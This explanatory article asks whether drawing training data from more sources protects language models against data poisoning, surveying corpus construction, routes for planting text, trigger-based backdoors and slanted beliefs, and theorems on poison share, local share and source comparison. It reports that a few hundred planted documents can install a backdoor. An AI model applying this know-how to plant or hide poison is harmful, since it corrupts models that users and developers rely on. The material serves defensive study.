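# Does Drawing Training Data from More Sources Limit the Damage from Data Poisoning?

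## The claim that many sources protect a model

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Those examples are called *poison*, and the rest of the data is called *clean data*. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem vulnerable to this kind of attack because they learn from far more text than any staff could read, most of it written by strangers. Many people believe that the variety of sources protects a model, because no single attacker can control much of the text and therefore can't do much harm. Whether that follows depends on how developers gather the text and what kind of harm the attacker intends.

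### How a training corpus comes together

A *corpus* is the body of text a model learns from. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage, the model trains on trillions of tokens of general text, learning to predict each token from the ones before it. *Fine-tuning* comes later and shapes how the model responds to people, using much smaller, chosen datasets such as questions paired with good answers or harmful requests paired with refusals.

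Most companies don't publish the details of their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did so for its open models in *Olmo 3* (2025). The team started with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, odd lengths, heavy repetition and languages other than English removed about 85% of them. Removing exact copies and near-copies then cut the remaining 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The team used software to sort these by topic and estimated quality, trained many small models to decide how much of each group to use, and used the better text more than once. Of the final 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% came from ordinary web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.89% from computer code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

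Commercial developers draw on a wider range. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It lists Common Crawl, pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected, material from partnerships, private datasets from third parties, conversations with users of its products (subject to their privacy settings), and work commissioned from vendors and experienced professionals. It also lists *synthetic data*, meaning text that other models wrote, some of it from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives much the same list for Claude Opus 5 and adds physical texts that the company acquired. Developers now use synthetic text in pretraining too. The corpus in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a recent language model, mixes natural text with reworked web pages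 and with problems and solutions that a generator made from scratch.

A *source* is a party or site that supplies training data and that an attacker could compromise as a unit: a blog, a forum, a firm of contractors. This is a narrower meaning than the one in most corpus descriptions, where "Common Crawl" counts as one source among half a dozen. Common Crawl is a channel through which a huge number of separate sites arrive. (It would also be a source in its own right for anyone who managed to tamper with the archive itself.)

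### How an outsider's text gets in

Putting text on the public web takes no special access. Anthropic points out, in a plain-language account of data poisoning, that models learn partly from personal websites and blog posts, so anyone's writing might end up in a corpus. An outsider does not even need a website, because many pages carry text from visitors. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, list the conditions that must all hold for such text to reach a corpus. The page has to accept outside text, the crawler and text-extraction software have to keep it, and the developer's filters have to let it through. The *inclusion probability* is the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a finished corpus, and it is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the step before. The attacker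 has little direct control over any of them, because site owners decide the first, and developers and their data suppliers decide the rest.

Web pages can also change hands. A curated dataset may consist of links, and whoever later takes over a linked address controls what people download from it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, treats this as a practical threat. It rates raw web crawls as riskier still because no trusted curator has reviewed them.

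Fine-tuning data are vulnerable in a different way, because outside contractors write much of them. An attacker could infiltrate those contractors, though Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of tampering with the web. Synthetic data add an indirect route, since a model trained on poisoned data may generate text that carries the effect into the next corpus without a second attack.

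### Three kinds of damage

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Some attacks degrade a model's performance in general, while others change its behaviour only on a few chosen inputs or on inputs that contain a particular feature. A similar division is useful for language models.

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the *trigger*, is in the input. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests unless they include a certain phrase. Experimenters usually report the *attack success rate*, the percentage of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A good backdoor doesn't change how the model responds to other inputs, so testers who don't know the trigger can miss it. Some backdoors make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The model still works normally for everyone who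 never types the trigger, though the gibberish can look like a general loss of quality.

*False or slanted beliefs* need no trigger. The model repeats an untrue claim, or favours one company over its rival, whenever the subject comes up. Graf and colleagues compare this to propaganda, with the attacker using the model to try to influence its future users. Testers can find such a slant without secret knowledge if they think to ask about the subject.

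*General loss of quality* means that the model gets worse at ordinary text. One way to measure it uses perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a passage, where lower is better. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, train two models alike except for the poison, test both on the same clean text, and compute

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

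If perplexity rises from 10 to 10.5, Δ is 5%. Developers are most likely to notice this kind of damage because, according to NIST, the attacks that cause it usually show up in standard performance measures.

### The claim, and what it would need

In a lesson for programmers, the security software company Snyk advises using diverse datasets where possible, to limit the effect of any one corrupted source. A stronger version of this argument assumes, as researchers studying pretraining poisoning long did, that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that is 10 billion tokens, or about 6.5 million documents of the average length in Olmo 3's mix. Someone who rewrote every page of Wikipedia and Wikibooks would still control less than 0.05% of Olmo 3's corpus. To reach 0.1%, the attacker would have to compromise other sites, with different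 owners and defences. The planted text would also sit beside many unpoisoned pages on the same subjects, and a developer who compared them might notice something wrong.

That is a good case, and it contains three separate arguments, which can fail separately.

**Dilution.** Adding clean data lowers the *poison share*, the fraction of the training data that is poison, usually written ε. The appeal of the argument is easy to see in the quantity that training tries to reduce, the average error over all examples:

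average error = (1 − ε) × (average error on clean data) + ε × (average error on poison).

The poison's weight in this sum shrinks as ε shrinks. The NSA guidance therefore recommends adding non-malicious data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them to begin with. Dilution protects a model only if the damage falls as the poisoned share falls. A small weight does not guarantee this, because a large model may be able to fit the poison without fitting the clean data any less well.

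The added data also have to be relevant to what the poison targets. Suppose 40 honest pages and 40 planted ones discuss an obscure medicine. Adding ten million pages about cooking and football reduces the poisoned share of the whole dataset to almost nothing, but half of the pages about the medicine are still poisoned. The *local share* is the poisoned fraction of the examples relevant to a given kind of input. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in honest text, the local share among examples containing the trigger is 100%, and no amount of ordinary clean data will lower it.

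With more sources, an attacker has to compromise more parties, provided that the attack needs more than one source and the sources are *independent*, meaning that no single act compromises several of them. Both conditions are doubtful. One operator with automated accounts can post on thousands of sites, so the number of sites is a poor measure of the number of parties. Olmo 3's list of ingredients has a separate entry for mathematical web pages, but they also came from Common Crawl. A synthetic dataset inherits whatever its generator learned.

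The second condition matters even when sources are compromised independently. Suppose each source has a 1% chance of being compromised. Going from 10 equally sized sources to 100 raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 9.6% to 63%, but lowers the chance that compromised sources make up a tenth or more of the corpus from 9.6% to less than one in a million. Adding sources therefore almost rules out an attack that needs a tenth of the data, but makes an attack that needs only one compromised source more likely to succeed.

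**Comparison.** A developer can detect a poisoned source by comparing it with honest sources that disagree with it. The NSA guidance suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. It also suggests screening for statistical oddities and combining several models, in the hope that poison reaches only a minority of them. Of the three arguments, this is the only one that requires the developer to do something. Ordinary training mixes all the documents together without checking whether one source contradicts the rest, so the developer has to record where each document came from and use that record. Some theorems about data grouped by source show how much such a record can help. The honest sources must also overlap, because a page on a subject that no other source covers can't be checked this way.

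Poison must also look different from clean data. NIST says methods for cleaning training sets rely on this difference, and that they work better against backdoors when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data. Diluting the poison therefore makes it harder to find by comparison, because a smaller share leaves a fainter pattern. Deduplication can also hinder comparison, because a developer who keeps one copy of each text, as the Olmo 3 team largely did, discards the evidence of how many sites carried it unless someone counts the copies first.

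### Poison share and poison count

The *poison count* is the absolute number of poisoned documents or examples. It is easy to confuse with the share, because in casual talk both are simply "how much" poison there is. A small example pulls them apart. Ten sources supply 1,000 documents each, and an attacker owns one of them. The developer then moves to 100 sources, which can mean several things:

| Change | Documents in all | Poison count | Poison share |
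|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start: 10 sources, attacker owns one | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Add 90 clean sources of the same size | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Keep the corpus at 10,000 documents, spread over 100 sources | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Add 90 sources, of which the attacker owns nine | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% |

Corpora usually grow by adding clean data, which only dilutes the poisoned documents. With S equal sources and one attacker, the attacker's share is 1/S, so going from 10 sources to 100 cuts it from 10% to 1%, but the model still trains on all 1,000 poisoned documents. Dividing a corpus of fixed size among more sources does reduce that number, because the attacker supplies fewer documents. In the last row, the attacker's contribution grows in proportion to the corpus, so the share stays the same. This can happen when the new sources are not independent of the attacker's original one.

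If the damage depends on the share of documents that are poisoned, the developer who added 90 clean sources has made the attacker's job ten times harder. Getting back to 10% would take about 10,000 further poisoned documents for every 90,000 clean ones. If the damage depends on the number of poisoned documents, those sources gave no protection, and adding more helps the attacker, who needs the same few documents as before and has more places to put them. The question is contested, and the answer may depend on the kind of damage. Souly and colleagues report that about 250 documents were enough for a backdoor at every corpus size they tried, whereas Halder and colleagues model general loss of quality as a function of the share.

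## What can be proved when a fixed fraction of the data is bad

Statisticians studied bad data long before anyone trained a language model, and most of their theorems concern the poison share, not the poison count. The usual starting point is a model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, writes it as

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH.

F₀ is the distribution of the clean data, H is any other distribution, and F is the mixture the analyst has to work with. Each data point comes from F₀ with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε, and nothing marks which points came from H. Huber was thinking of gross errors in measurements, but since H can be anything, this *contamination model* also covers an attacker who chooses the most damaging H. The model ignores where the data come from, so a bad share of 1% counts the same whether it comes from one site or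 a thousand. Theorems about the model therefore apply only to the argument from dilution, not to the other two arguments for variety.

### The mean and the median

Suppose the analyst wants to estimate the centre of the clean data, which is zero. The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × (mean of H), and the mean of H can be arbitrarily large. At a poison share of 1%, bad values of 100 move the average by 1, and values of a million move it by 10,000.

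The *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth, when the bad points can take any value. Frank Hampel developed the idea in a 1968 thesis, and David Donoho and Huber later gave a version for finite samples. One bad point among n is enough to ruin a mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which is practically zero in a large sample. The median, or middle value, has a breakdown point of about one half. If an attacker replaces 500 of 1,001 numbers, the median still lies between the smallest and largest of the 501 unchanged ones. Loh notes that no estimator can have a higher breakdown point than the median if adding a constant to every number adds the same constant to the estimate.

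The breakdown point only tells an analyst when the damage becomes unlimited. To see how far the median moves before that, take clean data from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker does most harm by putting all the poison on one side, say far to the right. Half of the mixture must lie below its median b, and everything down there is clean, so

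(1 − ε)Φ(b) = ½, which gives b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ(b) is the fraction of the bell curve that lies below b. The shift is about 0.14 standard deviations at ε = 10% and 0.013 at 1%. For small shares it is close to 1.25ε. A developer who adds 90 clean sources to ten existing ones, and so cuts the share from 10% to 1%, reduces the worst possible shift by a factor of eleven. Dilution does what its supporters expect here.

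More data would not help if the same fraction of it were bad. At ε = 10%, an attacker can produce exactly the same mixture from clean data centred at −0.14 and from clean data centred at +0.14. An analyst with infinitely many data points would know the mixture perfectly and still could not tell which centre was true. Any answer is off by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases. Loh uses a version of this argument to prove that no estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the median.

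Ordinary sampling error behaves differently, because it shrinks as data accumulate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) gives a formula that combines the two kinds of error. When an analyst estimates the means of d quantities from n contaminated data points, the best achievable squared error is of the order of

max(d/n, ε²).

Collecting more data shrinks d/n but does not change ε². With 100 quantities and a poison share of 1%, the two terms are equal at about a million data points, ignoring constants. Beyond that, adding data with the same 1% of poison gives almost no improvement, but adding clean data still helps because it lowers ε. An estimator called Tukey's median can achieve the error in the formula in principle, but computing it becomes intractable when there are many quantities.

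### Error floors for pooled data

Computer scientists have proved similar limits for machine learning. In the standard setting, a learner receives labelled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and must find a rule for labelling new ones. The rule's error is the fraction of new, clean inputs it labels wrongly. The examples arrive in one pool, with no record of who supplied each.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an attacker write each example with probability ε. They proved that, for all but trivial problems, no learner can guarantee an error below

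ε/(1 − ε),

which is 11.1% at ε = 10% and 1.01% at ε = 1%. Their proof constructs two possible truths that lead to identical data. In a simplified version, two spam rules agree about everything except newsletters, which make up a ninth of clean mail. Rule A counts newsletters as spam and rule B does not. The attacker controls 10% of the examples. If rule A is true, honest newsletters marked "spam" make up 10% of the pool (nine tenths of a ninth), and the attacker adds an equal number marked "not spam". If rule B is true, the attacker does the opposite. The learner receives the same evenly split labels in both cases. Whichever rule it settles on, there is a case in which it mislabels every newsletter, and newsletters are 11.1% of clean mail. Collecting ten times as many examples would only produce ten times as many of each label.

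*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) considers a stronger attacker, who inspects the whole clean dataset before choosing which examples to replace. Each replacement removes a true label and adds a false one, so the attacker can create the same confusion when newsletters are 20% of clean mail, by relabelling half of them. This raises the floor to 2ε. An outsider who posts new web pages is more like Kearns and Li's attacker. Someone who takes over existing pages is closer to the stronger attacker because they also remove honest text, though few outsiders could inspect a developer's whole dataset beforehand.

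Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues point out in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) that both floors hold however large the dataset is. Their own theorems show that this changes when the learner knows which source supplied each example. These results also depend on an attacker choosing the errors. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when labels are wrong at random, provided that fewer than half are wrong. Random mistakes are spread over all the inputs, so correct labels outnumber them everywhere, whereas an attacker can put all the mistakes on the newsletters.

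The two floors apply to learners that give one fixed answer for each input. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out what a learner can achieve if it may answer at random. On the disputed newsletters, such a learner can toss a coin and be wrong only half the time, whichever rule is true. These are the lowest errors that a learner can guarantee in each case:

| Attacker | One fixed answer | Randomised answers | At ε = 10% |
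|---|---|---|---|
| Writes each example with probability ε | ε/(1 − ε) | ½ × ε/(1 − ε) | 11.1%, or 5.6% randomised |
| Sees all the data, then replaces a share ε | 2ε | 1.5ε | 20%, or 15% randomised |
| The same, but the learner knows how often each clean input occurs | 2ε | ε | 20%, or 10% randomised |

Blanc also found that a learner with fixed answers does worse than one that randomises only because a single input may recur many times in the data. Without such inputs, it can roughly match the learner that randomises.

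None of these floors reaches zero when the poisoned share is constant, but all of them fall roughly in proportion to that share. For a developer concerned about average error, diluting the poison tenfold lowers the worst case about tenfold. The floors also assume the strongest possible attacker and the hardest possible problem, so real poison at a share of 1% may do far less damage than the theorems allow.

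### When most of the data are bad

Once the attacker supplies half of the data, no learner can be sure of a single good answer. The bad half may be an exact copy of the good half, shifted some distance away, and then nothing in the data shows which half is real. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) instead proposes *list-decodable learning*, in which the learner returns a short list of candidate answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth.

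The method works because bad data that resemble the good data can't bias the answer much, while bad data that pull hard in some direction look different enough for an algorithm to separate them into their own cluster. If a fraction g of the data is good, and σ measures how widely the good data spread, one of the candidates for the mean will be within about σ/√g of the true value, leaving out constants and logarithms. That is roughly 3σ when only a tenth of the data is good. A developer can then pick from the list using a small set of examples verified by hand, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

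An attacker is unlikely to supply most of a web-scale corpus, but could much more easily supply most of the pages about one obscure subject. Checking a few documents by hand could be useful there. But these guarantees require the good data to follow a well-behaved distribution, and nobody has shown that text about an obscure subject does.

### Why ordinary training is not a robust estimator

The mean is the number with the smallest average squared distance to the data, and the median is a number with the smallest average absolute distance. A point pulls harder on the mean the farther away it is, so one extreme value can outweigh all the others, whereas every point pulls equally hard on the median. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved more generally that minimising an average penalty gives a breakdown point of one half if the penalty is symmetric and a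 point's pull never weakens with distance but stays below some fixed limit.

Language models also train by minimising an average loss. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.7 for a probability of one half, 6.9 for one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. Because the loss has no upper limit, a planted sentence can have a very large loss if the model gives it a very low probability, and training reduces that loss by making the sentence more probable.

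Blanc notes that a learner reaches the fixed-answer floors if it minimises its number of mistakes on the training examples, so averaging alone is not the problem. Each mistake counts as one however confident the learner was, so no example can count for more than another. Language models don't train this way, partly because the number of mistakes doesn't change when the parameters change slightly, so the training algorithm has no direction to move in.

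The comparison between a language model and a mean is also loose. Bad data can shift an average by any amount, but a model's error rate can't exceed 100%, and developers commonly cap the size of each training update. So although ordinary training lacks the median's guarantee, a tiny share of poisoned data won't necessarily wreck the model.

Loh warns that outliers can be hard to recognise without a fairly robust estimate to begin with, and that several of them may hide one another. This can make it difficult to remove suspicious data before training. For example, ten bad values close together shift the average towards themselves and widen the apparent spread, so none of them looks extreme.

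### Why average error does not bound a backdoor

All these guarantees concern averages over clean inputs, which may never contain a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger occurs in one clean input in a million, failing on every such input adds at most one millionth to the model's average error. A model could therefore have a proven average error below 0.01% and still fail whenever the trigger appears.

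*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that under some conditions a poisoned linear model gives the same output as a clean one on every clean input, so no test on clean data could reveal the attack. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes a single artificial neuron that separates two classes, a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to ε², where ε is the poisoned share of the data, even while the backdoor works on a large fraction of triggered inputs. Cutting that share tenfold therefore makes the change in accuracy about a hundred times smaller, which helps an attacker stay hidden.

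Average error can also be misleading when there is no trigger. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who picks one ordinary input in advance and aims all the poison at it. One example is a marketing campaign that tries to make a model trained on shopping forums associate one product with good experiences. The paper measures error as the fraction of inputs on which such an attacker could succeed. When a perfect rule exists, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is of the order of d × ε. Here d is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the learner is by the largest number of inputs that its possible rules can label in every combination.

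With d = 100 and a poison share ε of 0.1%, d × ε is 10%, again ignoring constants. The same share could force an average error of only about 0.2%. The attacker may be able to spoil any one input chosen from that tenth of the inputs, but can't spoil them all at once. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) found that when no perfect rule exists, the best guarantee on the added error is of the order of √(d × ε), up to logarithmic factors, and that a learner needs randomness to achieve it. In the same example, √(d × ε) is about 32%.

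These bounds still fall as the share of bad data falls, so dilution makes targeted attacks on ordinary inputs harder. But the bounds are of little use for a large neural network, because d is so large that the bound exceeds 100% even when the share is tiny.

### The local share

In the earlier example of the obscure medicine, the local share was one half. To work it out for any input x, let p(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen clean document bears on x, and q(x) the same chance for a poisoned document. A random training document is then clean and relevant with probability (1 − ε)p(x), and poisoned and relevant with probability εq(x). Dividing the second probability by the sum of the two gives

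local share = εq(x) / (εq(x) + (1 − ε)p(x)).

Now let the corpus contain M poisoned documents and N clean ones, so that ε = M/(M + N). The total size cancels, leaving

local share = Mq(x) / (Mq(x) + Np(x)).

The numerator is the expected number of relevant poisoned documents, and the denominator is the expected number of relevant documents, poisoned and clean. The rest of the corpus does not affect the ratio. An attacker who writes only about x has q(x) = 1, while p(x) may be tiny.

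Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor, in a corpus with ten million clean ones. All 250 are relevant to the input in question. The developer then doubles the clean corpus by adding either more text of the same mix or text on unrelated subjects.

| What the poison targets | Relevant clean documents | Local share | Doubled, same mix | Doubled, unrelated text |
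|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A widely covered subject | 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.12% | 0.25% |
| An obscure subject | 500 | 33% | 20% | 33% |
| A trigger found in no clean document | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The poison share of the whole corpus falls from 0.0025% to 0.00125% either way, but the local share falls only if the new sources cover the same subject. Even then, cutting the local share on this obscure subject from 33% to 1% would take 24,750 clean documents about it, nearly fifty times as many as before. A developer could get there by adding 24,250 documents on the subject, whereas expanding the corpus with the same mix of text would take almost 500 million documents in total.

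How often a model is wrong depends on how it chooses its answers as well as on the local share. With a local share of 33%, a model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data exactly would be wrong a third of the time, if every poisoned document gave the attacker's answer and no clean one did. If the same model always gave its most likely answer, it would not give the attacker's answer until the local share passed one half. Real models also learn from documents on related subjects, so relevance is a matter of degree. A document that the developer uses several times counts several times.

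A local share of 100% doesn't guarantee a backdoor either. It means that no clean document contradicts the poison, but a model may learn nothing lasting from a handful of examples. Manoj and Blum (2021) proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, for some learners, the number of poisoned examples that suffices doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. It grows with the learner's VC dimension and the attacker's target success rate. Once there is enough clean data to learn the ordinary task, adding more doesn't change this number, so the attack can succeed while the poison share shrinks towards zero.

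Manoj and Blum assume a learner that fits its training data perfectly and has some of what they call *memorisation capacity*, which is roughly the number of irrelevant patterns it can store without changing its answers on normal inputs. In some of the learning problems they examined, the learner has no such capacity, so a backdoor of this kind is impossible. A large language model probably has a lot of memorisation capacity.

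The poison share does matter in Seddik and Seddik's model. The smaller it is, the more conspicuous the trigger has to be, although this requirement grows more slowly when the neuron can adapt its internal features to the data. Their result may differ from Manoj and Blum's partly because their clean inputs vary randomly in every direction, including the trigger's. Clean data therefore slightly affect how the model responds to the trigger, and adding more of them weakens the poison's effect. In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the clean data have nothing in common with the trigger. A trigger phrase that no honest writer uses seems closer to Manoj and Blum's case, but honest writers do use its individual words, so the proofs alone can't settle how much dilution would protect a language model.

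## What can be proved when data are grouped by source

In the newsletter example, an attacker who wrote 10% of a pool of emails could make two spam rules impossible to tell apart. Now suppose that ten mail companies supply 10,000 emails each, that the developer knows which company supplied each email, and that the attacker owns one of the companies. The nine honest companies each supply about 1,111 newsletters marked "spam", or 10,000 in all. To match them, the attacker has to fill an entire contribution with newsletters marked "not spam". The pool still contains equal numbers of newsletters with each label, but anyone who compares the companies' contributions will see that nine resemble one another and the tenth contains only newsletters.

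Konstantinov and colleagues worked out how much a learner can gain from this information. They consider N sources that supply m examples each. All honest sources draw from the same distribution. The attacker can replace the examples of a *corrupt* source at will, and α is the fraction of sources that are corrupt. Since the sources are equally large, α is also the largest share of the data that the attacker can poison.

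The proofs cover two kinds of attacker, both of whom know all the data and the learning algorithm. A *fixed-set adversary* controls certain sources from the start, as when hackers have broken into a few companies. A *flexible-set adversary* chooses which sources to corrupt, up to a limit, after seeing everyone's data. The flexible-set adversary is stronger because it can corrupt the sources whose clean data would have helped the learner most.

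### A learner that compares sources

The learner needs a way to measure how far apart two sources are. For this the paper uses their *discrepancy*,

d(i, j) = the largest value of |errorᵢ(h) − errorⱼ(h)| over all rules h,

where errorᵢ(h) is the fraction of source i's examples that rule h labels wrongly. The correct spam rule makes no mistakes on an honest company's emails and gets every one of the attacker's wrong, so the discrepancy between those two companies is 100%. When no rule performs very differently on two sources, it matters little which of them the learner trains on.

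The learner keeps a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the other sources is below a threshold. It then merges the kept sources and trains in the ordinary way. The threshold must allow for chance, because even two honest sources will differ a little. Let s(n) bound the gap between a rule's error on n clean examples and its true error, with high probability for all rules at once. This bound shrinks as n grows, often in proportion to 1/√n.

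If fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, and k is the number of clean ones, the theorem guarantees with high probability that

excess error ≤ 2s(km) + 6αs(m).

The *excess error* is how much more often the learner's rule is wrong than the best available rule. The first term is the usual error from having only km clean examples. The second is the error the attack adds. Unlike the error floors for pooled data, it goes to zero as the sources get larger, even if α stays the same.

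Each clean source estimates every rule's error to within s(m), so two clean sources differ by at most 2s(m). The learner keeps a source only if it is within 2s(m) of at least half of the sources. Clean sources are in the majority, so they all pass. A corrupt source that passes must be within 2s(m) of at least one clean source, so its estimate of any rule's error is off by at most 3s(m). Corrupt sources make up at most a fraction α of the data that the learner keeps, so together they distort the measured errors by at most 3αs(m). The learner then picks the rule with the lowest measured error. That rule's measured error may be too low and the best rule's too high, so the bound doubles to 6αs(m).

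The learner does not need to know α, and the second term vanishes when nobody is attacking. Against the flexible-set adversary, the simplified form of the bound replaces α in the second term with its fourth root, which is much larger when α is small (0.32 when α is 0.01). Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that the fourth root is an artifact of their proof.

### What merging throws away

Most developers merge their sources before training. The paper's second theorem shows that any learner that does this loses the guarantee, however robust its training method is. For some problems, even a fixed-set adversary can force an error above

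α/(8(1 − α))

with a probability of more than one in twenty. That is 1.4% when a tenth of the sources are corrupt, and no amount of data lowers it.

The proof repeats the newsletter argument with a kind of input that makes up a fraction α/(2(1 − α)) of clean data. On average, the clean sources contain half as many of these inputs as the attacker has examples, so the attacker has a fair chance of matching every one with a falsely labelled copy. The comparing learner can withstand this same attacker. The two theorems differ only because the comparing learner uses the record of which source supplied each example, while the other learner discards it.

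### When adding sources helps

The two terms of the first theorem are easy to compute for s(n) = 1/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Examples in all | Sources | Corrupt sources | Examples per source | 2s(km) | 6αs(m) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
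| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |

In the first three rows, the developer divides the same 100,000 examples among more sources. The damage from the attack falls to a third if the attacker still controls only one source, but triples if the attacker still controls a tenth of them. Smaller sources differ more by chance, so the learner has to tolerate larger differences between them (about six percentage points at 1,000 examples per source, compared with two at 10,000), and the attacker can exploit that tolerance in every source they control.

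A general formula makes the trade-off clearer. With T examples in all and c corrupt sources, α is c/N and m is T/N, so the second term equals

6c/√(NT).

If the total amount of data stays the same, the provable upper bound on the damage from poisoning falls as the number of sources grows when the attacker controls a fixed number of them, but rises when the attacker controls a fixed share. For example, suppose a developer replaces ten sources, one of them corrupt, with 100 sources a tenth the size. The guarantee is stronger if the attacker controls up to three of the 100, and weaker if the attacker controls four or more.

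In the last two rows of the table, the developer adds sources without shrinking them. This never weakens the guarantee as long as the fraction of sources the attacker controls doesn't rise. But if that fraction stays at a tenth, the damage from the attack stays at 0.006 no matter how many sources the developer adds.

The third theorem shows that no learner can escape this pattern altogether, although the figures above are upper limits and a better learner might improve on them. For any number of sources, a fixed-set adversary can force an error above α/(8m) with a probability of more than one in twenty. In the proof, the rare input is so rare that most sources don't contain it. The attacker has enough corrupt sources to copy every clean source that does, changing only the label on that input. Each source that gives one label then has an otherwise identical source that gives the other, so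 the learner can't find the right label by comparing sources. At the same α, adding more sources doesn't help, because the number of corrupt sources grows too; only making the sources larger does. If the number of corrupt sources stays constant as N grows, however, α shrinks and the learner does about as well as it would without an attacker.

The lower and upper limits on the damage from an attack are far apart. With ten sources of 10,000 examples each, one of them corrupt, the lower limit is about 0.0001% and the upper limit is 0.6%. Where the actual damage falls between them probably depends on the problem. For the related task of estimating an average from data on many machines, Konstantinov and colleagues cite a proof that an error on the order of α/√m is unavoidable, which has the same form as their upper limit.

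They also point out that honest parties gain from sharing data despite the risk. A company that trained only on its own 10,000 emails would have a guarantee of 2s(m), or 0.02. If it joined nine others, one of them corrupt, its guarantee would improve to 0.013.

Small sources are a problem for text from the web. A blog with 100 posts has an s(m) of about 0.1, so a learner would have to tolerate differences of 20 percentage points between honest blogs, and a blog with a fifth of its posts poisoned could pass as honest. A developer could combine small sites into larger groups, but a single corrupt site would then contaminate its whole group.

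### Estimating frequencies from small batches

A related line of work has the more limited goal of estimating a probability distribution rather than learning a full classifier. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) give the example of a company that wants its phones to suggest the next word, so it needs to know how often each word follows another. Millions of people each supply a *batch* of examples too small to be useful alone. Some of these people may be saboteurs, like the pranksters the paper mentions, who in 2006 made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure".

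Suppose half of all honest messages contain a certain word. In an honest batch of 100 messages, usually between 40 and 60 will contain it. Attackers who control a tenth of the batches could put the word in all of their messages and raise its overall frequency by five percentage points, but those batches would be easy to spot. If the attackers stop at 60 messages per batch to avoid notice, they raise the frequency by only one point. With batches of 10,000 messages, the usual honest range narrows to between 49% and 51%, and attackers who stay within it can raise the frequency by only a tenth of a point.

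Qiao and Valiant add up the errors in the estimated frequencies of all words. If a fraction α of the batches is corrupt, and the honest ones have m examples each, they show that no method can reliably get this total below

2η + α/√(2m),

even with infinitely many batches. Here η is the most that an honest person's true word frequencies may differ from the target. They also give an algorithm that comes within a constant factor of this limit, but it takes time exponential in the number of words, and the proof covers only cases in which fewer than one batch in 900 is corrupt.

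*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) removed both restrictions. Its algorithm finds sets of words whose frequency in some batches is far from the median across all batches. It then deletes some of those batches at random, choosing the most extreme ones more often. Each deleted batch has at least a 95% chance of being corrupt. In simulations, the algorithm ran in a fraction of a second. With up to 49% of the batches corrupt, it did nearly as well as an estimator given a list of the corrupt ones.

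The proven guarantee is much weaker than the simulated results. It limits the error to 100α√(log(1/α)/m), which at α = 10% improves on the floor for pooled data only when each batch has more than about 23,000 examples. The constant of 100 may be that large only because the proof is loose. But the first term in Qiao and Valiant's limit, 2η, is a more lasting obstacle, because using larger batches or more of them doesn't reduce it.

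### What gets past a comparison

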